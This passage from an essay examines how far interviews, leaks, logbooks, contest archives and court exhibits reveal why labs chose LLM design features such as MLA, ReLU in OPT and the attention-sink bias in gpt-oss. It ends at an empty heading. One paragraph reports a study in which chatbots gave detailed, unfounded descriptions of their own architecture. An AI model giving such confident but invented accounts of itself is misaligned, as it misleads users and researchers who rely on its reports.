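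Yang's seniority isn't enough to support his claims about benefits. He said that the modified Muon is twice as efficient as AdamW. That figure matches Liu and colleagues' estimate for much smaller models, so it probably doesn't come from a comparison at K2's size. He also presented Attention Residuals as a fix for the way residual connections dilute the contribution of deep layers, but the same design, under the name AttnRes, did badly in the Tencent tests. Moonshot evidently trusts its own results more than Tencent's, because Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, lists Attention Residuals in the company's next model, together with MLA.

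A different talk contains a number that anyone can check. Zhang, in *From Thinking to Doing*, an ICML 2026 talk on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 models, says that mixing six sliding-window layers with every global layer compresses the KV cache about sevenfold. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* gives the same figure. For a text of $T$ tokens and a window of $w$, the cache shrinks to

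$$\frac{T + 6w}{7T} = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{6w}{7T}$$

of its full size, which approaches one seventh when the text is much longer than the window. The saving therefore follows from the design. The reason for the design is less clear. In the abstract, Zhang puts it under the principle that stability over long tasks "requires architectural guarantees". For an earlier model, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) starts from the cost of computation and memory, then adds that a learnable attention sink made the mixture perform as well as full attention in the team's experiments. Xiaomi may have had new reasons by V2.5, or the talk may have put an old decision in terms that suited an audience interested in agents.

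Lin Junyang was a technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models until he announced his departure on 4 March 2026, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). Later that month, writing as a former employee, he explained in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* why Qwen had reversed a training decision. In early 2025 many on his team had wanted one model that could either answer at once or reason at length first, and Qwen3 offered both modes. The July update split them into separate models again. Lin gives two reasons. Users of the quick mode wanted short, cheap, predictable answers, and the training data for those conflicted with the data for long reasoning, so mixing the two carelessly made both modes worse. Many commercial customers also had no use for a combined model in bulk work.

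*Qwen3's Agentic Advance* confirms that Alibaba split the model in July 2025. The Qwen team announced at the time that it had consulted users and would train the two kinds separately to get the best quality from each. This supports the outline of Lin's explanation, but he is the main source for the difficulty with the data. He could certainly have known about it.

Lin could also have had a grievance. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* describes a reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money as the apparent causes of his exit. But his own essay doesn't read like an attempt to settle scores. He admits that "we did not get everything right" and treats the split as a sensible response to customers. People are more credible when they admit their own team's mistakes than when they complain about someone else's, though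 a writer who has just left a famous job also has reason to appear candid.

### The GPT-4 leaks

For closed models, anonymous accounts may be the only evidence available. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture in March 2023, and conflicting claims about it soon appeared. The Decoder reported that Semafor, citing eight anonymous sources, put the model at one trillion parameters. On 20 June, George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, claimed that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, who worked at Meta, supported the claim the same day, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Neither man worked at OpenAI. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a longer report. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises its main claims, which are that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers and uses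 a mixture of 16 experts, two of which process each token.

The later accounts agree on the total much better than on the structure:

$$8 \times 220 = 1{,}760 \text{ billion}, \qquad 16 \times 111 = 1{,}776 \text{ billion}$$

This could mean that two people had separately seen something accurate, or equally that one figure had circulated in the industry and its details had changed along the way. In the second case, Chintala's support added little. We can't judge how many witnesses there were without knowing where each of them got the number, and anonymity prevents that.

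SemiAnalysis also offered an argument that readers could test. To write one token for one user, a dense model must read all its parameters from memory. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte. Eight of Nvidia's H100 processors can together read about 27 terabytes per second, so even they could write at most about 27 tokens per second. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older processors and charging only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis concluded that the model used only some of its parameters for each token. The reasoning is sound if GPT-4 had over a trillion parameters, but that premise came from the leak, and a smaller dense model would explain the speed and price just as well.

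In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide with a model labelled "GPT-MoE 1.8T". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* notes that many took this to be GPT-4 and that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the leaked figures. Nvidia supplied OpenAI's processors and may well have known GPT-4's size, but the slide didn't name GPT-4, and its makers could have used the widely quoted figure. GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, though the number of experts is less certain.

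The leak is even weaker evidence of OpenAI's reasons. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI stopped at 16 experts partly because larger numbers are harder to train and generalise less well. DeepSeek-V3 later used 256 in each mixture-of-experts layer, but OpenAI's engineers could have acted in 2022 on a belief that more experts would cause trouble, even if that belief was wrong. Later technical results therefore can't confirm or rule out the reported reason.

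### Can people report why they made a choice?

Even a speaker with nothing to gain may be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

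Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an older experiment that is closer to invention. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swaying, as if by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said that it had just dawned on them. One, a professor of psychology, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited the swaying cord. Maier gave some people a useless hint beforehand, by twirling a weight on a cord, and they said the useless hint had helped them.

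Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by choosing a cause that seems plausible. A researcher's sincere account of why he added a component could be such a guess.

Critics have narrowed this conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the position effect shows up only in a comparison of many shoppers, which no single shopper could make. They also found the theory hard to refute, since its defenders could attribute any accurate report to a lucky guess. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubt that position itself was the cause. If shoppers looked from left to right and preferred each new pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before, they would often choose the final pair, and a shopper who denied caring about position would be right.

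How people are asked matters too. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly well what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but do worse when asked later why they did something. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had people choose between two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the chosen one for the other. People ordinarily noticed about a third of the swaps, but they noticed 80% after an interviewer had led them step by step back through the moment of choice. A journalist's single question about where an idea came from is much less thorough than that procedure.

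Choosing an attention mechanism also differs from choosing stockings. It takes weeks or months, and several people argue about it with test results in front of them, so they have often stated their reasons aloud. An idea that strikes one person while reading is more like the answer to Maier's puzzle. Practitioners are therefore probably better witnesses to why their team kept a change than to where the idea came from.

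Memory causes a further problem once people know the result. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Readers told that the British had won put it at 57%, although he had asked them to judge by the events in the passage. Those told that the Gurkhas had won rated a Gurkha victory as more likely. In a follow-up, Fischhoff told people to answer as though they did not know the result, but the bias remained.

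Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how well people remember their own predictions, also in 1975. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened and understate those for events they thought had not. The effect is common but modest, with an average shift of about 0.4 standard deviations across 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues combined in 2004.

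MLA had already worked, and had helped set off a price war, by the time Liang spoke to Waves. An AI researcher told Waves that at most companies such an idea would have died "at the decision-making stage" for lack of confidence. Now that MLA has succeeded, the survey of trends that preceded it can easily look like a path that led to it. It may have been, but the survey probably also suggested other designs that nobody now remembers. A logbook written before anyone knew the result would not be distorted by hindsight.

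### Who speaks, and to whom

Employers restrict what staff can say about unpublished work, sometimes even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Former employees under such terms may speak freely about a success but keep quiet about a bad decision, so their accounts could mislead even if everything they said were true.

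Interviews and posts also help companies recruit. Sun's post, for example, ends by inviting readers to apply for a job. Liang told Waves that anyone at DeepSeek could use its processors without approval and that he hired for passion and curiosity. His story of a young researcher whose idea won a team and months of computing time advertises that policy. The story may be accurate, and the policy may have produced MLA, but Liang had a reason to choose this example over one in which a manager assigned the problem. Recruiting can also give companies a reason to be honest about failures, since good engineers are likely to find an account of hard problems more attractive than a boast.

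People may also shape a story to get credit. Researchers outside a company can claim credit for its design changes too, as some who study attention sinks have done. Inside a lab, the person who speaks for a project is often its leader, who may be describing other people's work. Journalists also prefer to cover successes, so they have probably never interviewed the inventor of an attention mechanism that failed at DeepSeek in 2023 about it.

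The audience matters too. In 2024 Liang told Waves that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. Two years later he explained its culture and technical plans to investors, around the time of a funding round that raised more than 50 billion yuan. A Chinese outlet edited the transcript of that talk from more than three hours of conversation. Claude then translated the edited transcript into English, and a human edited the translation, which appears in Sinocism (2026). The English text is a reasonable guide to Liang's main arguments, but a claim about DeepSeek's history shouldn't depend on its exact wording.

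Small changes in translation can alter an account of how an idea arose. In the Chinese interview, Liang describes the MLA researcher with the phrase 突发奇想, which suggests a sudden, rather fanciful inspiration. ChinaTalk translates it as "just thought", which loses the suddenness. The same translation quotes a remark about DeepSeek's staff by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark twice, once as "unfathomable geniuses" and once as "inscrutable wizards". Clark wrote "inscrutable wizards" in English, and "unfathomable geniuses" is the result of translating his phrase into Chinese and back.

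### A model's description of itself

People sometimes treat a chatbot's answers about how it works as inside information. Khadangi (2026), in *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, examined such answers in 60 sessions, ten with each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. He asked the models about their current limits and the architecture they would prefer, then pressed for more detail. Most answers converged on a similar design, with a persistent internal workspace, memory, specialised modules and a mechanism for deciding when to stop. Some included exact dimensions and equations. GPT-6 Astra's answer, for example, included a disclaimer that the model could not inspect its full implementation, then a design with 128 memory slots and at most 32 rounds of computation.

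The models' answers became more specific during the sessions, but the models received no new evidence about how they were built. Published research already contains nearly all the parts of these designs, so shared training material could explain the resemblance. An accurate description of a fixed architecture should not depend on its intended audience, but when Khadangi changed how the request described the audience, the answers varied much more and the common design disappeared.

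Khadangi judged the similarity of the designs only qualitatively, and because he asked for preferred designs, he was partly asking the models to make something up. He also could not compare the answers with the real architectures, which the companies keep secret. Running the same test on open-weight models, where anyone can look up the number of layers, would show directly how often such descriptions are right. Even a correct description would not explain why the developers chose the design. They chose it before they trained the model, so whatever the model outputs about their reasons must come from text that someone else wrote or be made up.

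## What do records made during development show?

A contemporaneous record is a document that people write while they are still making a decision, such as a logbook, a discussion thread or an internal message. It is usually better evidence of motive than a later account because its writers don't yet know what will work. They can't leave out a theory because it turned out to be wrong or present a lucky guess as a plan, and they record attempts that later fail as well as those that succeed.

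Historians of science have long used laboratory notebooks for this purpose. In 1881 Louis Pasteur vaccinated sheep against anthrax in a public trial and let people think he had weakened the bacteria by exposing them to air. In a 1995 book, the historian Gerald Geison used the notebooks to show that Pasteur's collaborator Charles Chamberland had made the vaccine with potassium dichromate.

Records made at the time also have gaps. Two engineers may settle a question in conversation and write down only the setting they changed. Someone may reject an idea without telling anyone, or a manager may make a decision in a meeting that the team's log doesn't cover. People also write for particular readers. Someone writing a log for the next person on shift will include what that person needs, and someone requesting computing time will make the best case for approval. If an idea isn't in a log, that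 is only weak evidence that nobody considered it.

### Meta's OPT-175B logbook

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model built to match GPT-3. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing "all our notes documenting the development process", including a day-to-day logbook, which runs to 114 pages.

Susan Zhang, one of the project's lead researchers, described the work in a talk that December. According to Teague's unofficial notes on the talk, *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), five engineers had about 1,000 graphics processors for three months and expected the training itself to take 33 days. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, adds that a bug in the code for splitting the model across processors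 wasted some of the early tuning runs.

The team wrote in its logbook that "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." At that rate, 33 days of training would cost about $2 million, and a four-hour pause to investigate a fault would cost $10,000. These costs made it attractive to try the next plausible setting without first finding out why the last one had failed. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the finished paper, covers efficiency and hardware failures in its account of training but doesn't mention this pressure.

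The paper also explains the model's settings more simply than Teague's notes do. Zhang and colleagues write that they largely followed GPT-3 for transparency and to reduce the risk of instability. According to the notes, the team began with settings from other work in its own lab and moved towards GPT-3's during that first month, often reversing a change soon after making it. The team probably followed GPT-3 both for stability and because it lacked the time to find better settings.

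One departure from GPT-3 gets no explanation in the paper. GPT-3 used the GELU activation function, and OPT uses ReLU. Teague places the switch in run 11, the first attempt at a full run, among several measures against instability. There is a plausible numerical reason for it. The common formula for GELU contains a cube:

$$\text{GELU}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}x\Big(1 + \tanh\big[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715\,x^3)\big]\Big)$$

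The team stored the model's weights in a 16-bit format that can't represent numbers above 65,504. If the software also calculated the cube in that format, an input of 41 would produce a number over the limit, since $41^3 = 68{,}921$. ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, so it avoids this risk. Readers of the paper could easily assume that the team had compared the two functions and found ReLU more accurate.

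Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about what failed. They report, for instance, that they switched from AdamW to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), saw progress stall, and switched back. But Teague's notes mention an attempt to approximate SGD, which may not be the same experiment. One way to imitate SGD without changing optimisers is to make the small constant $\epsilon$ in AdamW's update very large:

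$$\frac{\eta\, m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\, m$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ the running average of the gradient and $v$ the running average of its square. As in SGD, the step no longer depends on $v$, but it also shrinks by a factor of $\epsilon$ unless someone raises $\eta$ to match. A team that forgot to raise it would see training stall and might wrongly blame SGD. Neither Teague nor the paper explains how the approximation worked, so the failure is weak evidence that SGD couldn't have trained the model.

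Summaries of a record can also introduce errors. Teague gives the training budget as 300 million tokens, but the paper's learning-rate schedule covers 300 billion. *OPT-175B*, an online reference page, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, and notes that Zhang has given the length as 56 days. The page's author had not searched the logbook to explain the seven-day difference.

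The way the team worked also limits what can be learned from the logbook. Teague reports that the team had no formal process for systematic experiments and that the engineers made most decisions through debate. The log can show what they did next, but a reader would have to guess at many of the arguments they rejected.

### BLOOM's design record

BigScience, a collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. With so many people spread over 38 countries, the project had to write a great deal down. It published notes from weekly meetings, training logs and separate papers on its experiments. Before training the final 176-billion-parameter model, the team compared training objectives in models with 6.7 billion parameters, and position encodings, activation functions and normalisation in models with 1.3 billion.

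BigScience went against the result of these tests when it gave BLOOM an extra normalisation step directly after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The idea came up during trial runs at 104 billion parameters, which BigScience described in its code repository as a way to "learn how to deal with training instabilities". The surviving logs of those runs, *tr8b-104B-logs*, include a folder for an experiment labelled "bnb", with three files whose names contain Unix timestamps from 3 November 2021. The label probably refers to bitsandbytes, a software library that recommended this normalisation step. Another folder, *tr8b-104B-debug2*, holds saved copies of the model labelled "emb-norm".

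The finished paper is consistent with these records and explains the decision. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write that the extra step made the 104-billion-parameter model much more stable. The small-scale tests showed that it also made a model worse at tasks whose prompts contain no examples, but the team kept it to avoid instability. A reader couldn't infer that reason from the small-scale results alone, which make the choice look like a mistake, or from the final architecture alone, which suggests that the step improved the scores.

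The paper also reconsiders the extra normalisation with hindsight that the November logs lacked. The trials used the same 16-bit format as OPT, while the final run used bfloat16, which gives up some precision to represent far larger numbers. Researchers had since blamed the older format for many instabilities, so Le Scao and colleagues concede that BLOOM may not have needed the extra normalisation. They could revise their account of its effect without obscuring why they first added it, which is easier with logs to consult.

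The paper records a few more reasons that readers couldn't infer from the model. ALiBi, BLOOM's method of encoding position, was designed to let models handle longer texts than those they had trained on, but BigScience adopted it because training went more smoothly and scores rose even at the original length. The team didn't test a mixture of experts because it knew of no widely used code for training one at scale on its hardware, a reason that no ablation table could show.

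A later guide, *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, recalls another episode from the 104-billion-parameter trials. Training kept failing within the first few thousand steps until the team realised that the random starting weights were too large. The software's default standard deviation was 0.02. The guide names the paper the team consulted, *Transformers without Tears*, which recommends

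$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5h}}$$

for a model whose vectors have $h$ entries. For the width of 16,384 that the team first planned, the formula gives 0.0049, about a quarter of the default. This account is retrospective, but it is specific enough to check: it names the fault, the source of the remedy and the numbers, and the project's logs and saved settings could confirm or contradict them.

### One result, two decisions

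Marin, a project begun at Stanford, develops language models in public. Its researchers open a GitHub issue (a numbered discussion thread) for an experiment and attach the results. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists these issues with conclusions, often one line long.

Several concern z-loss, an addition to the training loss that Google had used in PaLM. Softmax turns a model's score $z_i$ for each possible next token into a probability $p_i$:

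$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \text{z-loss} = \alpha\,(\log Z)^2$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the scores from drifting upwards together until they cause numerical problems. The z-loss adds a penalty for this drift, scaled by a small constant $\alpha$.

In GitHub issue 916, Marin's researchers reported that scores exploded while they were lowering the learning rate further than before at the end of training, and that z-loss helped. In issue 935, they considered whether to use z-loss by default, and the conclusion reads, "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." GitHub numbers issues in the order people open them, so the problem in issue 916 probably prompted the question in issue 935, although someone may have written either conclusion later.

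Hugging Face tested z-loss for SmolLM3 and decided against it. In the Smol Training Playbook, the team explains that z-loss changed neither the training loss nor the scores. They left it out because their implementation slowed training and they hadn't optimised it by the time the main run began. Marin had also found z-loss harmless in its comparison, but wanted protection against a problem it had already met. An outsider comparing the two finished models might wrongly assume that the difference had a deep architectural reason.

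Marin's list also includes ideas that the team dropped. One was muP, a set of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with a model's width, so that settings tuned on a small model also work for a large one. In issue 621 the researchers judged it "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". Most technical reports would include less than this, but the remark doesn't make clear whether muP performed worse or was just too much trouble. Three trials of reformatted text, from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange, produced no major improvement over the control. If one of them had succeeded, a normal paper would probably have described it and left out the other two.

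The list is still selective. A script generates it, people edit it by hand, and it includes only experiments with at least one run or report, so it omits ideas that Marin's researchers rejected before running anything. The Smol Training Playbook is further from a contemporaneous record, because Hugging Face wrote it after releasing the model. It draws on logs from the time, but Hugging Face already knew how the model had turned out when it chose which experiments to include.

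OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows what even an open project's reports can leave out. The institute releases its data, code and hundreds of intermediate copies of its models. Its first OLMo paper, in early 2024, listed a 65-billion-parameter model as still in training, with the number of tokens to be decided. The newsletter Interconnects later published a discussion with the team, and its introduction mentioned a "not-so-secret failed 70B run early in 2024", probably the same one. In the discussion, the team said the failure had prompted them to look for ways to make training more stable. The report on OLMo 2 presents many of the resulting changes, including QK-norm, and knowing about the failed run helps explain why so much of the report is about stability.

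### Design changes as a public contest

The nanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first set records, has close to the documentation a historian would want. Each record has a date, named contributors, a time and a log of the run, and the rules require enough repeated runs to show that the model reaches the target loss on average.

Even here, it can be hard to isolate the effect of one change. A record from October 2024 cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2. Its entry lists four changes: QK-norm, squared ReLU, setting some weight matrices to zero at the start, and padding the embedding table to a size that suits the hardware. We know who made the changes and when, but the 7.1-minute saving is for all four combined.

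OpenAI's Parameter Golf, held from 18 March to 30 April 2026, produced a much larger archive. A contestant's code and compressed model had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight processors. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, calculated from the probabilities $p_t$ that the model gave to the correct tokens:

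$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p_t}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Contestants submitted their entries as pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, so GitHub preserved each entry's author and date. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyzed 2,037 of these pull requests in July 2026. The best score that OpenAI verified before the deadline was 1.058, down 13.6% from the starting model's 1.2244. About a fifth of this reduction came from a change to the evaluation rather than the model. The original evaluation cut text into separate blocks, so tokens near the start of a block had almost no context. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context and lowered the score by 0.032.

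Paudel and Sheshappanavar estimated each technique's contribution by comparing the average scores of entries with and without it, using the 1,430 entries with usable scores. This comparison favours techniques that appeared late, because the entries using them also included improvements others had already made. They therefore repeated it among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, and most of the gains disappeared. GPTQ, a method of compressing a trained model, went from an apparent gain of 0.155 to a small loss.

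The main exception was n-gram backoff, which predicts the next byte by counting what followed the same few bytes earlier. Contestants mixed its predictions with the neural network's. Its apparent gain fell from 0.180 to 0.080 but remained larger than any other technique's. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that it improved even strong entries.

That conclusion looks shaky. Every entry in the restricted group scored below 1.10, so the entries without n-gram backoff must have averaged less than 1.10, and those with it

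$$\text{less than } 1.10 - 0.080 = 1.02$$

This is better than the best verified score of 1.058, so the finding must depend heavily on scores that contestants reported themselves and OpenAI had not confirmed. Only about 21 entries, or 5% of the group, used the technique. Paudel and Sheshappanavar had already excluded 48 entries below 0.9 because they suspected the test text had leaked into the model, and a milder leak could produce scores around 1.0. The technique may well help, but we would need to rerun some of these entries with and without it to find out.

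Paudel and Sheshappanavar stress that their comparisons are observational and that contestants usually changed several things at once. They identified techniques mainly by searching for keywords, which can miss techniques with unusual names. The archive is excellent evidence of who proposed a technique and when, but weaker evidence of its effect, even though most entries come with a score.

### Internal experiments in *Kadrey v. Meta*

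Companies seldom publish their internal messages, but a lawsuit can force them to. In 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Documents unsealed in the case include results from ablations in which Meta's researchers added books from LibGen, a large pirate library, to a model's training data. The model did better on standard tests both when they added fiction alone and when they added fiction together with books on science and technology.

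Other messages concern the decision to use the data. In an email, a product director called LibGen essential to matching the best published results and proposed that Meta not disclose its use. According to an internal memo, the generative AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ". In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta said only that the training data came from a variety of sources. For this one decision, the exhibits show where the data came from, why Meta used it and, in part, who approved it, none of which a reader could learn from the report.

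The same case shows how the choice of what to test can serve an argument. An expert witness for Meta said that adding a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, which was indistinguishable from noise. Meta's researchers had tested a large collection of books. Both results can be correct, because a collection can matter a great deal even if the effect of removing any one book is too small to detect. The researchers wanted to know whether to use the collection, while Meta's lawyers wanted to show that an individual author's work was worth little to the company.

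The subject of a lawsuit determines which records become public. A copyright case exposes experiments on data, but the authors' lawyers had no reason to ask why Llama normalises its vectors in a particular way. A trade-secret case might reveal more about architecture. Lawyers on each side pick the exhibits that help them, companies withhold the legal advice they received, and judges allow some material to stay sealed. The chosen messages may be genuine but unrepresentative of the discussion around them. Employees who have seen colleagues' emails appear in court may also write less down, so later cases could yield poorer records.

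### How far do open projects represent closed labs?

Closed labs may make decisions differently from these projects. OPT's engineers copied published settings partly because they lacked the computing power to search for their own. A lab with many times as much can run the comparisons they skipped, so it may rely less on precedent and more on measurement. It may also have findings nobody outside has seen. Open projects borrow mostly from published work, so their records can't show how a lab uses private research, including research by its own interpretability team.

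In their open projects, Marin and Hugging Face want outsiders to learn from their experiments, so they explain failures that a company might prefer not to disclose. Contestants in Parameter Golf want a lower score within a 16-megabyte limit and have no customers to serve. A commercial lab may choose its components for a different mix of reasons.

There are also reasons to think the differences are modest. OPT came from a large company, and its loss divergences and restarts resemble the loss spikes and rollbacks that DeepSeek described for V4. In both the experiments in the *Kadrey* exhibits and Marin's trials of new text, developers added the data, trained a model and compared the scores. Labs buy similar processors and hire from one another, which spreads habits as well as ideas.

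In the decisions reconstructed here, people gave instability, speed, cost, available software and test scores as their reasons. No one cited a discovery about what particular attention heads or circuits compute. The sample is small and mostly from projects without large interpretability teams, so it is much better evidence that ordinary engineering often suffices than that interpretability never contributes. The closest anyone came to looking inside a network was at Meta, where engineers monitored activation sizes, noticed that values in the final layer spiked when training diverged, and used this to decide where to restart.

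## Did research on attention sinks change how labs build attention?

The attention heads in gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, can leave part of their attention unassigned. A month later Alibaba announced Qwen3-Next, whose heads use a gate to much the same effect. Both changes have links to research on attention sinks, the tendency of heads to put much of their weight on a text's first tokens regardless of what those tokens mean. Because that research examined the internals of trained models, these two designs are among the better candidates for changes influenced by interpretability. The case for that influence is fair for OpenAI but weaker for Alibaba, whose researchers seem to have found their gate by experiment and connected it with sinks afterwards.

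### Where a head puts attention it doesn't need

Suppose an attention head links pronouns to names, and the current token is a comma in a text with no names. The head's softmax weights must add up to one, so it still passes on a mixture of the values it can see, whether or not they are useful. Trained models get around this by putting the unneeded weight on one token, usually the first, and keeping that token's value small. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) found that in a 124-million-parameter model, the value vector at the first position was only 0.42 times as long as those at later positions.

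The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. The model can therefore treat it nearly the same way in every text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models in the first position. At least 98% of the tokens developed the extreme internal values that usually accompany sinks, but they rarely did so in later positions.

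Several researchers had noticed parts of the attention sink phenomenon before it had a name. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT, an early transformer, put surprising amounts of attention on full stops and separator tokens, and suggested that this let a head do nothing. In June 2023 Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues linked such heads to extreme values that make a model hard to compress, and tried a gate on attention as one remedy. A month later Evan Miller argued in a blog post, "Attention Is Off By One", that softmax should have an extra 1 in its denominator so that a head could output almost nothing.

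The term "attention sink" comes from StreamingLLM, a method that Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues published in September 2023. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao was an intern at Meta that summer and had to make a language model handle conversations longer than the texts it had trained on. When the KV cache kept only the most recent tokens, perplexity rose sharply as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Xiao plotted the attention patterns of Llama 2 and saw that heads in most layers were attending to those first tokens. Dropping them had removed a large part of softmax's denominator. StreamingLLM therefore keeps the first four tokens permanently, along with a window of recent ones, and models that used to break down after a few thousand tokens stayed stable for 4 million.

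If this account is accurate, an observation about attention heads led directly to a fix, but the fix changed how people run a finished model, not its design. Xiao and his colleagues came closer to a design change when they trained two models with 160 million parameters, one with a sink token at the start of every text. That model needed to keep only its sink token to stay stable, while the ordinary one needed to keep four tokens.

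### The bias in gpt-oss

OpenAI built an outlet into the softmax itself. In gpt-oss, the weight that a head gives to token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\exp(b) + \sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

where $s_j$ is the head's score for that token and $b$ is a single number that the head learns. Take three tokens that all score 0. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 1/3. With $b = 0$ the extra term is $\exp(0) = 1$, so each weight falls to $1/(1+3) = 1/4$, and a quarter of the attention goes nowhere.

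The bias has little effect when some token has a high score. If one of the three scores rises to 5, the weights add up to 0.993. But if all three fall to −3, the weights add up to only 0.13, and the head nearly switches off. Ordinary softmax can't do this, because its weights depend only on the differences between scores.

Fixing $b$ at 0 gives Miller's proposal, so the gpt-oss formula is off-by-one attention with a constant learned separately for each head. This adds so few parameters that even a small benefit would have justified them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 36 layers with 64 query heads each, which makes 2,304 values of $b$ among 116.8 billion parameters.

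### What OpenAI's wording supports

In the card's only sentence on the bias, OpenAI describes it as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", with two citations, and says it lets a head attend to no tokens. Xiao read this as more than a comparison, writing in the MIT HAN Lab post the week of the release that the card "explicitly attributes" the choice to StreamingLLM.

The card says only that the bias is "similar to" off-by-one attention and attention sinks. Xiao's post compares the two designs under the heading "Two Paths to the Same Solution", which suits parallel work better than borrowing. But "similar to" doesn't rule out borrowing. In the same part of the card, OpenAI calls its placement of normalisation "similar to GPT-2", an earlier OpenAI model which it says gpt-oss builds on. OpenAI uses a stronger phrase, "following GPT-3", for the alternation of full and windowed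 attention, but not for the bias.

We can safely conclude that by August 2025 someone at OpenAI knew of both ideas and thought the bias did the same job. The wording doesn't show whether anyone there had read either work before trying the bias, or whether OpenAI had already used it in a closed model. StreamingLLM came out nine months before the models' training data ends in June 2024, so it had time to influence the design, but the design could also have come from an older internal project.

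If OpenAI did borrow the idea, the formula suggests it came more from Miller than from Xiao. A StreamingLLM sink token has a learned key and a learned value, so the attention it receives varies with the query, and its value contributes to the output. The bias in gpt-oss is the same for every query and has no value to contribute. However, Xiao reports in the MIT HAN Lab post that a model trained with Miller's fixed constant still needed several initial tokens to stay stable. OpenAI may have made the constant learnable because of that result, or because doing so is a routine thing to try.

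Other writers have since given motives that aren't in the card's architecture section. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) says that StreamingLLM and gpt-oss both use sinks "for streaming stability". Xiao suggests, in what he labels as speculation, that the bias helped OpenAI store the models in about four bits per parameter, since sinks tend to come with the extreme values that make compression difficult. The connection is less direct than it sounds, because OpenAI compressed the weights of the experts, whereas the extreme values appear in the vectors that pass through the network.

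A better guess is that OpenAI added the bias because of the windows in gpt-oss. Half of the layers let a token attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, so in most of a long text their heads can't reach the first token, which is their usual sink. Xiao's experiments had shown that a model can fail when the first tokens drop out of its window, and Xiaomi later combined its own windowed layers with a learnable sink. But in the model card, OpenAI doesn't connect the window with the bias or compare models with and without the bias.

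### How the Qwen team came to its gate

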